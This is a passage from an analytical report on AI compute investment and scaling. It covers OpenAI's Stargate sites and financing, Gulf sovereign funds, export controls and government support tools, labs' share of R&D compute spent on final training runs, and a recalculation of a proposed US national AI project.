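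OpenAI meanwhile made separate agreements under the Stargate name. In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle planned another 4.5 gigawatts of capacity. Two months later the partners named five more sites, which brought planned capacity to 7 gigawatts and planned spending to more than $400 billion over three years, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). Oracle is to own the chips at five of the seven American sites and SoftBank at the other two.

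AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730 billion of signed computing contracts for OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle for Stargate. The contracts are hard to value because these are face values that include optional amounts, and most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms. The Oracle contract alone is more than eight times OpenAI's 2026 revenue, which Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) puts at about $36 billion. OpenAI can pay only if it grows roughly as planned, to $350 billion of revenue in 2030. Even then, it expects to spend $278 billion more cash than it takes in from 2026 to 2030.

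Oracle also has to find money before OpenAI pays. In November 2026 it raised about $20 billion, half from new shares and half from bonds paying 7 to 8.65 percent interest. It then announced that it had all the funding it needed for the contract and that any media report to the contrary would be wrong (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). But the plan also relies on credit from suppliers, advance payments from customers and hardware that customers provide (EconoTimes, 2026, *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract*), so Oracle's claim assumes that other companies, possibly including OpenAI, will supply part of the money.

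### One campus running

All of the running capacity is in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* follows the site through satellite images, permits and company statements:

| Date | Computing equipment | H100-equivalents | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 103 megawatts | 127,000 | $3.9 billion |
| December 2025 | 206 megawatts | 255,000 | $7.8 billion |
| May 2026 | 412 megawatts | 509,000 | $15.6 billion |
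| September 2026 | 618 megawatts | 764,000 | $23.4 billion |
| November 2026 | 824 megawatts | 1,019,000 | $31.2 billion |

Oracle confirmed the September figure. The November figure is Epoch AI's estimate and may be a little early, since Oracle still described the campus as "nearly complete" on November 20. If the estimate is right, Abilene has the second-most computing power of any known AI data center, after Colossus 2.

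The other six sites had nothing running in April 2026, when Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* put the planned total at over 9 gigawatts, including power for cooling. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* still found no power online at SoftBank's Texas site. The largest of the six, in New Mexico, should have 5.1 million H100-equivalents in late 2028, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*.

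Nobody has published a total for money spent at the unfinished sites. Their buildings and power plants might cost $80 billion to $150 billion, and if builders have done 10 to 20 percent of the work, they have spent roughly $10 billion to $30 billion. Total spending would then be between $35 billion and $60 billion, so the first $100 billion clearly was not spent immediately. At an even pace toward $500 billion, spending would have reached about $230 billion by now. It could still catch up, because construction spending usually comes late in a project, when the chips, which are the largest cost, are installed.

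Workers began clearing the land at Abilene in May 2024, eight months before the Stargate announcement, and needed about 29 months to fill the site. xAI built Colossus 2 to a slightly larger size in 15.5 months. The first two buildings at Abilene went up very quickly, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that later ones fell behind schedule and that equipment failures shut the site down for days at a time in its first winter. Excluding chips, the developer, Crusoe, paid $19.2 billion per gigawatt for the site and its gas plant, compared with the usual $9 billion to $11 billion for buildings without a power plant.

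Abilene has kept OpenAI near the trend in training compute but has not put it ahead. The whole campus, running for 100 days at 40 percent utilization, would perform 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 8-bit arithmetic. Extending the fivefold trend to December 2026 gives between 4.8 and 8.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, depending on which model the trend starts from. Oracle says that OpenAI trained Astra-6 at Abilene. The campus had at most half its present computing power until September, so a 100-day run before then could not have exceeded about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP under the same assumptions.

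Trump promised that his administration would support Stargate with "unprecedented speed and urgency", but state officials have had more control over its pace. In 2024, Texas approved Abilene's first gas plant six days after the application. In March 2026, New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline to the Stargate site in that state. Texas stopped approving gas plants for data centers for two months in 2026, then on November 19 permitted 2.6 gigawatts of gas engines for the next Stargate campus, in Shackelford County. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) notes that the state's governor-elect had campaigned on pausing all data center permits.

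### What the Gulf funds could add

The governments of the Persian Gulf have invested decades of oil and gas income through sovereign wealth funds. The five main ones held close to $4 trillion in 2025. Some do not publish their totals, so the figures are approximate:

| Fund | Assets, 2025 | How easy to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | $1.1 trillion | mostly listed shares and bonds |
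| Kuwait Investment Authority | $1.0 trillion | mostly listed shares and bonds |
| Public Investment Fund (Saudi Arabia) | $0.9 trillion | mostly Saudi companies and building projects |
| Qatar Investment Authority | $0.5 trillion | mixed |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | $0.3 trillion | many private companies |

Perhaps $1.6 trillion of this is in assets that the funds could sell within a year without a large loss. They would not put all of it into AI, because the savings are meant to support their countries when oil income falls. If they were willing to move 10 to 20 percent, they could raise $160 billion to $320 billion in a year. Both percentages are guesses, and a government that saw AI as a matter of survival might move a much larger share. The funds could also borrow against the assets instead of selling them, but the assets would still be at risk.

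Such a sum would add 9 to 18 percent to the $1.8 trillion that private finance might supply for the whole industry in 2027. The true addition would be smaller, because Gulf funds already buy AI shares and bonds, and to raise cash quickly they would have to sell American securities in the same markets where the hyperscalers are trying to raise money. The funds could make far more difference to a single developer. OpenAI plans to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, or about $171 billion a year. One year of determined Gulf investment could roughly double that annual budget or more, if OpenAI could get enough chips.

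Actual commitments are much smaller. MGX closed a $49 billion AI fund in July 2026, one of the largest ever. 卜, in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, cites plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, a little over 1 percent of the hyperscalers' 2026 capex. Nagraj (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*, reports that institutional and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe took part, so not all of the fund is state money.

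Larger totals can be misleading. Abu Dhabi's financial center has claimed more than $100 billion of AI capital, but Dina (2026) points out in *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?* that the center described the money both as held there and as already spent, and that half of it is one fund. MGX took part in four funding rounds in early 2026 that raised $237 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), but other investors supplied an unknown share, probably a large majority. MGX and its partners also bought the American company Aligned Data Centers in a deal valuing it at $40 billion, including debt. That purchase mostly changed who owned existing sites. The buyers then committed another $5 billion, which is more likely to pay for new ones (Rahman, 2026, *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned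 Data Centres after closing acquisition*).

### Where the chips may go

A Gulf government that wants the computing power at home also needs US permission. American export rules cover advanced AI chips even when they are made in Taiwan, because the designs and manufacturing tools depend on American technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many chips most countries could buy. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before it took effect, and negotiated with individual countries instead.

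That month the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In exchange, the UAE agreed to finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. Under a preliminary plan, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Approvals came slowly, and in November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. A GB300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so each company could buy close to 90,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than one of the eight buildings at Abilene holds.

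OpenAI and its partners plan to use 1 gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus for Stargate UAE. According to IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026 and were still a target in mid-November. For now, Gulf investors can most easily produce a large cluster by paying for one in the United States, where they compete with other investors for the same chips, sites and power. A surge inside the Gulf would need US approval for every large shipment, so the US government could stop it.

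### China and the European Union

China's government has put large sums into making chips. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national semiconductor fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, to invest over many years. In January 2025 it added a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. Local governments and state banks have invested more, and the boundary between state and private investment is often unclear.

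Chinese companies spend more than these two funds but far less than their American rivals. Ramesh (2026), in *Wall Street expects US artificial intelligence spending to top $1 trillion*, reports that large Chinese cloud companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, are expected to invest $84 billion in AI infrastructure in a year. That is 60 percent more than in 2025 but about a ninth of the $757 billion forecast for the four largest American spenders in 2026. Analysts attribute the gap partly to US export controls. If a country cannot buy the best chips, even a larger data center budget gets it fewer or worse ones, and state money may do more good in chip factories. New factories take years to build, so this spending is unlikely to cause a sudden jump in compute, but it could make one possible later.

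The European Union announced its main program, InvestAI, in February 2025 with a headline figure of €200 billion, most of which was investment it hoped to attract from companies. The program set aside €20 billion for four or five "gigafactories", data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If those were Blackwell chips like the ones at Abilene, the gigafactories together would have 1.0 to 1.3 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Abilene alone. The EU did not finish changing its rules to allow the program until January 2026. The gigafactories might matter a good deal to European researchers, but they are too small and too late to raise the amount of compute used to train frontier models.

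### How a government can speed up private spending

The fastest way for a government to raise AI spending may be to make private investment safer or cheaper, which doesn't require it to buy chips or choose training runs.

A **loan guarantee** is a government promise to repay lenders if the borrower fails to. Lenders then accept a lower interest rate or finance projects they would otherwise have refused. If a guarantee cut the rate on $100 billion of debt from 8 percent to 5 percent, the borrower would save $3 billion a year. American budget law makes guarantees look cheap because Congress has to set aside only the expected loss. If officials expected to lose 10 percent, a $10 billion appropriation would support $100 billion of loans. If AI revenue disappointed, the actual loss could be several times larger because all the borrowers would be in trouble at once.

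**Tax treatment** can give companies more cash to spend without any new program. A law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they install it. At the 21 percent corporate rate, $1 billion of servers reduces that year's tax by $210 million, compared with $42 million if the company spreads the deduction over the usual schedule. The total saved is the same but comes earlier. In 1940, aircraft manufacturers would not build new plants until they won a similar concession. A tax credit is worth more because it pays part of the cost. In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to extend the 35 percent credit for chip factories to AI data centers. The credit could be worth almost $11 billion for a site that cost as much as Abilene.

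A **purchase commitment** gives a builder a customer that lenders trust. In July 2025 the US Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials, a mining company, a minimum price for ten years and promised buyers for all the magnets from its new factory. No commitment of that size exists for computing. The department's contracts with four AI developers that month were worth up to $200 million each, which is less than two days of Anthropic's computing bill at its late 2026 rate.

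The government can also take an **equity stake**, which supplies money that the company never has to repay. A stake adds to a spending surge only if the money is new. In August 2025 the government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, but that money came from grants it had already awarded and not yet paid, so Intel gained little new funding.

### The dispute over a guarantee

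In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could help finance AI computing. Critics called the idea a bailout in advance. Friar later said she had meant only that government and industry should each play their part, as Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) recounts. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout.

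The idea goes back to at least 1862, when Congress gave railroad companies alternating square miles of land beside their tracks and lent them money for 30 years at low interest. The railroads also issued their own bonds against the same assets. Brookings argues that the public took the risk while the owners kept the profits, and that Congress had to create a regulator in 1887 to stop railroads from overcharging captive customers. But the support did get the line built, so someone who wants a spending surge could cite the same history as a reason to offer public support again, with conditions attached from the start.

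OpenAI has since found a private guarantor in Nvidia. In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio that SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is building with at least 10 gigawatts of new power infrastructure. Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 gigawatts. If OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia will reportedly cover the loss, up to $105 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The first 800 megawatts should start running in 2028.

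The Nvidia deal weakens the claim that the buildout needs federal backing, since a private company has offered support on a scale that only governments once could. But Nvidia would probably have to pay just when demand for its chips had fallen. Broadcom's promise to the lenders who finance Anthropic's chips has the same flaw. A government could pay more easily because it raises money from the whole economy, so its guarantee would be worth more to lenders in a crash.

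By late 2026 OpenAI was asking the government for less. It pledged on November 5 to pay for all the electricity and grid upgrades its data centers need and to protect other customers if it cancels a project. It also asked lawmakers to make some of these duties compulsory and to reward companies that use less power when the grid is under strain (both are described in Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). On November 3, Democrats had won Congress after campaigning for curbs on data center construction, and voters had approved dozens of local limits. A federal guarantee would now be even harder to pass than when Friar suggested one, unless a foreign threat changed opinion.

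### Compared with companies

Only a large state can raise more money than the technology companies. The five hyperscalers plan to spend about $795 billion in 2026, which is more than the UAE's yearly output and well above what all the Gulf funds together could probably free up in a year. The United States could spend more than the hyperscalers, as its spending in the Second World War showed.

How fast a backer acts depends more on who decides than on whether the backer is public. A few people control Abu Dhabi's investments, and MGX became a founding funder of Stargate within a year of its own creation. Musk chose the Memphis site about as quickly as he raised the money for it. Legislatures are slower unless they are frightened. Congress began approving huge defense budgets within weeks of Germany's invasion of France, while the European Union took eleven months to change the rules for its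 gigafactories.

The clearest advantage states have is that they do not need to make a profit. The US government never expected the Manhattan Project to earn back its $2 billion, and a government that feared a rival could pay for a training run that no investor would fund. Sovereign funds have much less of this freedom. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX made about $20 billion when Anthropic's shares began trading. MGX has also invested in several competing developers, which suggests that it cares more about returns than about which laboratory wins, and it now owes returns to outside investors. Guarantees and tax breaks have a similar limit, because they make a project less risky or less expensive but leave the decision to companies that expect to make money from it.

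## OpenAI's compute budget: a larger run without new spending

New money takes months or years to become working chips, even when it comes from a state. A laboratory could enlarge its biggest training run sooner, without spending more, by giving that run more of the chips it already has. The possible gain is large because the leading laboratories use most of their compute for other things. In 2024, OpenAI put about a tenth of its research compute into the final training runs of the models it released.

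### A tenth of the research budget

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate this share for OpenAI and two smaller Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Z.ai:

| Company | Period | Spending on research and development (R&D) compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
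| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. None of these figures includes the cost of serving customers.

MiniMax and Z.ai went public in January 2026 and had to publish what they spent on computing. Denain and Wu compared a year of each company's spending with the models it released in the year starting one quarter later, because companies pay for training before a release. To convert each model's FLOP into dollars, they assumed that chips rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour and usually run at 15 to 35 percent of their top speed.

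MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without that model, the share is 12.2 percent. Z.ai's published spending leaves out hardware the company owns, so its true share is probably lower than 12.3 percent.

The OpenAI estimate is based on documents that investors received in September 2024 and journalists later saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the $1 billion was only one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed two years, which makes the research compute $2 billion and the total $5 billion. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over four years, the total was $7 billion and the share for final runs was about 7 percent. TechSpot reports that all of OpenAI's R&D expenses came to $7.81 billion in 2024,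 so $5 billion for computing is plausible.

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of what OpenAI spent on final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of these ranges gives a cost of almost $400 million, but the extremes give $130 million and $1.2 billion. At 40 percent utilization, the middle values also imply about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times Epoch AI's separate estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. If that separate estimate is right and utilization was 40 percent, OpenAI's final runs took only about 4 percent of its R&D budget.

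Better measurements exist for Moshi, a much smaller project, because the French laboratory Kyutai gave researchers its logs of 3,534 training runs for the speech model. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) found that the final runs used less than 4 percent of the computing time. Design and tuning took 71 percent, and debugging and failed runs took almost 14 percent. The final run's share was higher for more familiar work. Developing Moshi's underlying language model, a fairly standard design, took 6.5 times as much compute as its final run, while developing the novel speech model took about 40 times as much as its own. A tenth is therefore a reasonable estimate of the final run's share at a frontier laboratory, though the true share could be half or twice that.

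### From a tenth to a half

If a laboratory raises the share of its R&D compute that goes to one run from 10 percent to 50 percent, the run becomes five times as large. That equals one year of growth at the usual fivefold annual rate, or between 1.2 and 0.9 years if the true trend is between 4× and 6× a year. A laboratory that started from MiniMax's 22.6 percent would make its run only 2.2 times as large, which equals half a year of growth at the fivefold rate.

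The laboratory could do this only by also making the run longer. A run that uses 10 percent of a year's R&D computing in four months occupies 30 percent of the R&D chips. Using 50 percent in four months would require one and a half times as many R&D chips as the laboratory has. An eight-month run could use that much computing by occupying three quarters of the R&D chips. But the trend would keep rising during the extra four months, so the laboratory would finish about eight months ahead of the trend instead of a year.

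OpenAI's actual stock of chips leads to a similar result. At the end of 2025 it had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, roughly half of it available for R&D. A training run using that half for the first six months of 2026, at 40 percent utilization and with 8-bit arithmetic, would have used 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The fivefold trend reaches between 2.5 and 4.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the middle of 2026, depending on whether it starts from Grok 4 or GPT-4. The run would therefore have been seven to eleven months ahead of the trend, or two to six months ahead with 16-bit arithmetic.

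A laboratory can redirect chips quickly because they are already in buildings with power and cooling. In March 2025, OpenAI's new image generator attracted more users than the company could serve, so it moved chips from research to keep the service running. Greg Brockman, its president, described this as "sacrificing the future for the present", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. OpenAI could move chips from serving users to training just as quickly, although engineers would still have to prepare the data and software for a much larger run.

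A laboratory can make this jump only once, because after giving half of its R&D compute to one run, it can at most double that share. If it returned to 10 percent the next year while its total computing power grew fourfold, as OpenAI's has been doing, its next run would be 20 percent smaller than the last. To keep increasing the size of its runs from the higher level, it would have to permanently accept a smaller share of its compute for other research.

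Laboratories may also use up the reserve gradually, as Epoch AI expected in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025). If a laboratory's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year while its largest run grows fivefold, the run's share of that power doubles every year and rises from 10 to 50 percent in 2.3 years. The laboratory would then have much less left for a sudden jump.

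### What the laboratory gives up

In the example, the laboratory cuts its other R&D computing from 90 percent of the budget to 50, a reduction of 44 percent. Much of that computing is used for experiments to find better training methods. Epoch AI estimates that such methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. If this progress slowed in proportion to the cut, after a year the laboratory would need 1.6 times as much compute for the same result as it would have without the cut. That is probably too pessimistic, since the laboratory would drop its least promising experiments first and could still learn from rivals. The loss would also mostly affect the next model, after the one-time gain was over.

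The laboratory could instead take chips from paying users. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its revenue was 1.72 times as much, according to Sacra. Anthropic does not say how much of that spending went to serving customers rather than research. If half did, diverting $1 billion of that computing to a training run would have cost about $3.4 billion in sales. Anthropic blamed a fall in its profit margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, so it probably had few idle chips to divert.

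A bigger run also puts more money at risk. Brockman has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that is for R&D, a run that used 50 percent of the R&D compute would cost $12.5 billion, compared with $2.5 billion at the usual 10 percent. Trial runs reduce this risk, but they need some of the same chips.

Finally, the chips are in different places. In a training run, each group of chips processes its own part of the data, and the groups must repeatedly combine their results before continuing. A slow connection between two sites can therefore leave all the chips idle. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, so both companies have dealt with this problem at some scale. Anthropic would have a further difficulty because it rents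 chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon, which need different software.

Even with fast connections, the need to move data limits how large a training run can be. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with existing technology, a three-month run cannot efficiently exceed 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Beyond that, the chips would spend more time moving data than calculating. The hypothetical OpenAI run in 2026 would have performed about a quarter as many operations per second as a run at that limit, so the distance between its sites would have been the more immediate problem.

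### How long a run can last

A laboratory can also enlarge a run by keeping the same chips on it for longer, though only up to the limit of about nine months. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* gives the reasoning behind such a limit. In a simple version, a laboratory has a fixed deadline and chooses when to start. If it starts *T* years before the deadline, it gets *T* years of computing, but its chips and methods are *T* years old by the end. With chips and methods together improving at a continuous rate *g*, the useful work is proportional to:

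**T × e^(−gT)**

This is largest when *T* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI uses annual growth rates of threefold for algorithmic progress and 1.35-fold for the computing speed a dollar buys, so *g* is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Including the uncertainty in both rates gives an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The shortest limit in Epoch AI's original analysis was six months, because that estimate also assumed a lab's budget would rise while it waited. Epoch AI now gives this assumption less weight, since engineers can add newly bought chips to a run in progress.

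Epoch AI estimates that, on current trends, frontier training runs will reach nine months around May 2027. If laboratories accepted runs of up to a year, it estimates that they would reach that limit around March 2029. Competition might stop runs from getting longer before then, because a laboratory that commits chips to one long run has fewer left to train a model it could release sooner.

Longer runs allow only a small jump. GPT-4.5 probably trained for about four months, so a run of 8.6 months on the same chips would use just over twice as much compute. But the fivefold annual trend would rise 1.85-fold in the additional 4.6 months, so the longer run would end only about 16 percent further above the trend, or about one month further ahead of it.

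### Where the chips went in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 OpenAI moved compute away from its largest runs. Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then post-train it to give useful answers. Until late 2024 most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then they found better ways to use reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens the approaches that succeed.

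Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance. These numbers are rough, but a saving of this kind is how OpenAI could make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 with a smaller final run. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. If GPT-5's run cost less than the $400 million estimated for GPT-4.5, it took under 5 percent of the 2025 budget, and giving it half would have made it more than ten times as large.

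OpenAI could not simply have applied reinforcement learning to GPT-4.5 on a huge scale. Experiments on a larger model take more time and compute, and the company did not have enough good training problems. It was also under pressure to release a model quickly because Anthropic's models were better at programming. Extra chips would have made a larger run possible well before anyone knew how to make good use of it.

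Reinforcement learning may have since made final runs larger again. By one estimate, developers were increasing the compute they used for it tenfold every four months. If that compute started at 1 percent of the amount used for pretraining, it would equal that amount after eight months, and tripling it again would double the run's total compute. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that the savings would last little more than a year and that OpenAI would return to larger runs.

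The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kantrowitz that a coming model called Spud was based on a new round of pretraining and about two years of research. But OpenAI closed its video app Sora in March to free chips for programming and business products that use Spud, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Tangermann's *Slopped Out*. The chips therefore went to serving customers. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that all the frontier companies were short of computing power for research and commercial work.

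The use of AI in research is growing too. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI's researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading laboratory will eventually give about 35 percent of its compute to experiments, 20 percent to producing training data and 20 percent to training runs. If one run received the entire 20 percent for training runs, raising its share to half of all compute would make the run only 2.5 times as large.

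## A US national AI project: the estimate worked through

A laboratory that wants a larger training run can redirect only its own chips, while a government could pool the chips of several laboratories and add public money. In 2024 an official commission asked Congress for a new Manhattan Project to do so. In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that by the end of 2027 such a project could achieve a training run about 500 times as large as any before it. Private companies have since outspent the hypothetical project, so its budget now matters less than its power to pool chips.

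### From a recommendation to the Genesis Mission

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. The first of the 32 recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* is to start a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the defense secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the higher of two ratings that require American suppliers to fill an order ahead of others. The recommendation does not include a spending figure.

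Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast something much larger earlier that year in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He assumes that training clusters keep growing tenfold every two years. The cluster of about 2026 would have a million H100-equivalents, use a gigawatt and cost tens of billions of dollars, which describes Colossus 2 well. The cluster of about 2030 would have 100 million H100-equivalents, cost over $1 trillion and need 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of US electricity production.

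Aschenbrenner thought that building it might take a national consortium. In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the government would take charge by 2027 or 2028, that the leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and that Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and power. His main reason was that no startup could protect such a system from Chinese spies. His precedent for such speed was spring 2020, when Congress went from ignoring Covid to appropriating more than 10 percent of GDP within weeks.

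The government has used the commission's language without adopting its plan. President Trump's November 2025 executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared its scale to that of the Apollo program. But the order directs the Energy Department to build a computing platform for scientific research. It doesn't mention AGI, provide new money or take chips from private owners.

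*White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that federal agencies had later committed over $5 billion to 278 Genesis projects. Even if they spent it all in one year, that would be 2 percent of the annual budget Berg and Ho assumed. In October, companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Kommersant's *Белый дом инвестирует $6 млрд в научные проекты* (2026) puts a White House package announced the same day at about $6 billion, but the package also covers nuclear reactors for space and may include the companies' pledges.

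Two other steps point toward more government control, though neither has gone far. In June 2026 Trump was open to the government owning part of the AI companies, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. By October he had named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", but Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no legal authority.

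### The estimate, line by line

Berg and Ho assumed that the government would start the project, pool private computing power under it, and spend a share of GDP similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They chose Apollo's share, and the rest is multiplication:

| Step | Assumption | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $244 billion a year for three years | $732 billion |
| Hardware | 80% of the budget | $586 billion |
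| Price-performance | 22 billion FLOP per second per dollar, rising 1.3× a year | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Length of run | 100 days | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP at full speed |
| Utilization | 40% | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Arithmetic | 8-bit instead of 16-bit, at twice the speed | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The starting price-performance works out to about $45,000 per H100. The chip itself costs $26,000, and the remaining $19,000 or so covers most of the servers and networking. In total, the money buys the equivalent of 17 million H100s.

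The estimate probably assumes too high a share of spending on hardware and too little growth in price-performance. Computing equipment is 68 percent of the total in Van Nieuwerburgh's cost breakdown for an AI campus, and Epoch AI now measures price-performance growth of 1.49× a year. Correcting both assumptions would leave the estimate almost unchanged.

Timing is a bigger problem. A 100-day run that finishes at the end of 2027 has to start in late September, only 2.2 years after the estimate was published. Counting only the chips bought by then would cut the result by a third, to about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, even if they were delivered instantly. Berg and Ho also assume that the project spends at Apollo's peak rate from its first day, though NASA took five years to reach that rate. If the project's spending as a share of GDP instead grew as NASA's did from fiscal 1962 to 1964, it would buy only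 a little over half as much computing power in three years.

Berg and Ho's second method starts from chips that companies were going to buy anyway. They multiplied Nvidia's data-center revenue by the US share of the world's AI computing power and depreciated the chips over four years, which gave an estimate of $99 billion of hardware in the country in mid-2025. They then projected Nvidia's sales forward and got about $230 billion a year of new hardware. This would amount to 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

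They estimate that a 100-day run on those chips would use 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The figure should be about 1.8 × 10²⁹ with the first route's 40 percent utilization and 8-bit arithmetic, and reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would take 65 percent utilization. The lower figure happens to be close to their headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹, so that estimate still holds after the correction.

### One year ahead, or two

Berg and Ho say that the project would put training compute about two years ahead of schedule. One can check this by extending the trend from Grok 3, the largest model when they wrote, to the end of 2027. From 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, training compute would reach 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP if it grew fourfold a year and 4.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP if it grew fivefold.

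| Size of the project's run | Lead if the trend is 4× a year | Lead if the trend is 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (first route) | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |
| 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (headline) | 1.5 years | 0.9 years |
| 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP (second route, as published) | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |

The headline run has a lead of about one to one and a half years. The lead rounds to two years only for the largest run and the slower trend. Earlier work at Epoch AI had asked whether growth of 4× a year could continue until a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of the decade, and Berg and Ho compared their result with that date. Epoch AI has since raised its estimate of the trend to 5× a year, which alone shortens the project's lead by more than half a year.

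Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the compute in the project's training run at no extra cost, and any private laboratory can do the same. Without the switch, the first route gives 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is two months ahead of the fivefold trend.

### New money or pooled chips

The two routes involve nearly the same annual spending, but they are different policies. In the first, the government buys $732 billion worth of new computing power. In the second, it takes control of what companies have already bought or will buy, and the country ends up with no more chips than it would have had anyway.

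Berg and Ho estimate in a footnote that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's computing power by 4 to 5, if its largest run used the same share of its chips as before. That equals 10 to 12 months of growth at a fivefold annual rate. The headline run is 4.3 times the size expected from the fivefold trend, so consolidation could account for the whole excess. The run is about eight times the size expected from a fourfold trend. In that case, consolidation accounts for two thirds to three quarters of the excess on a log scale, and new money adds at most four to six months.

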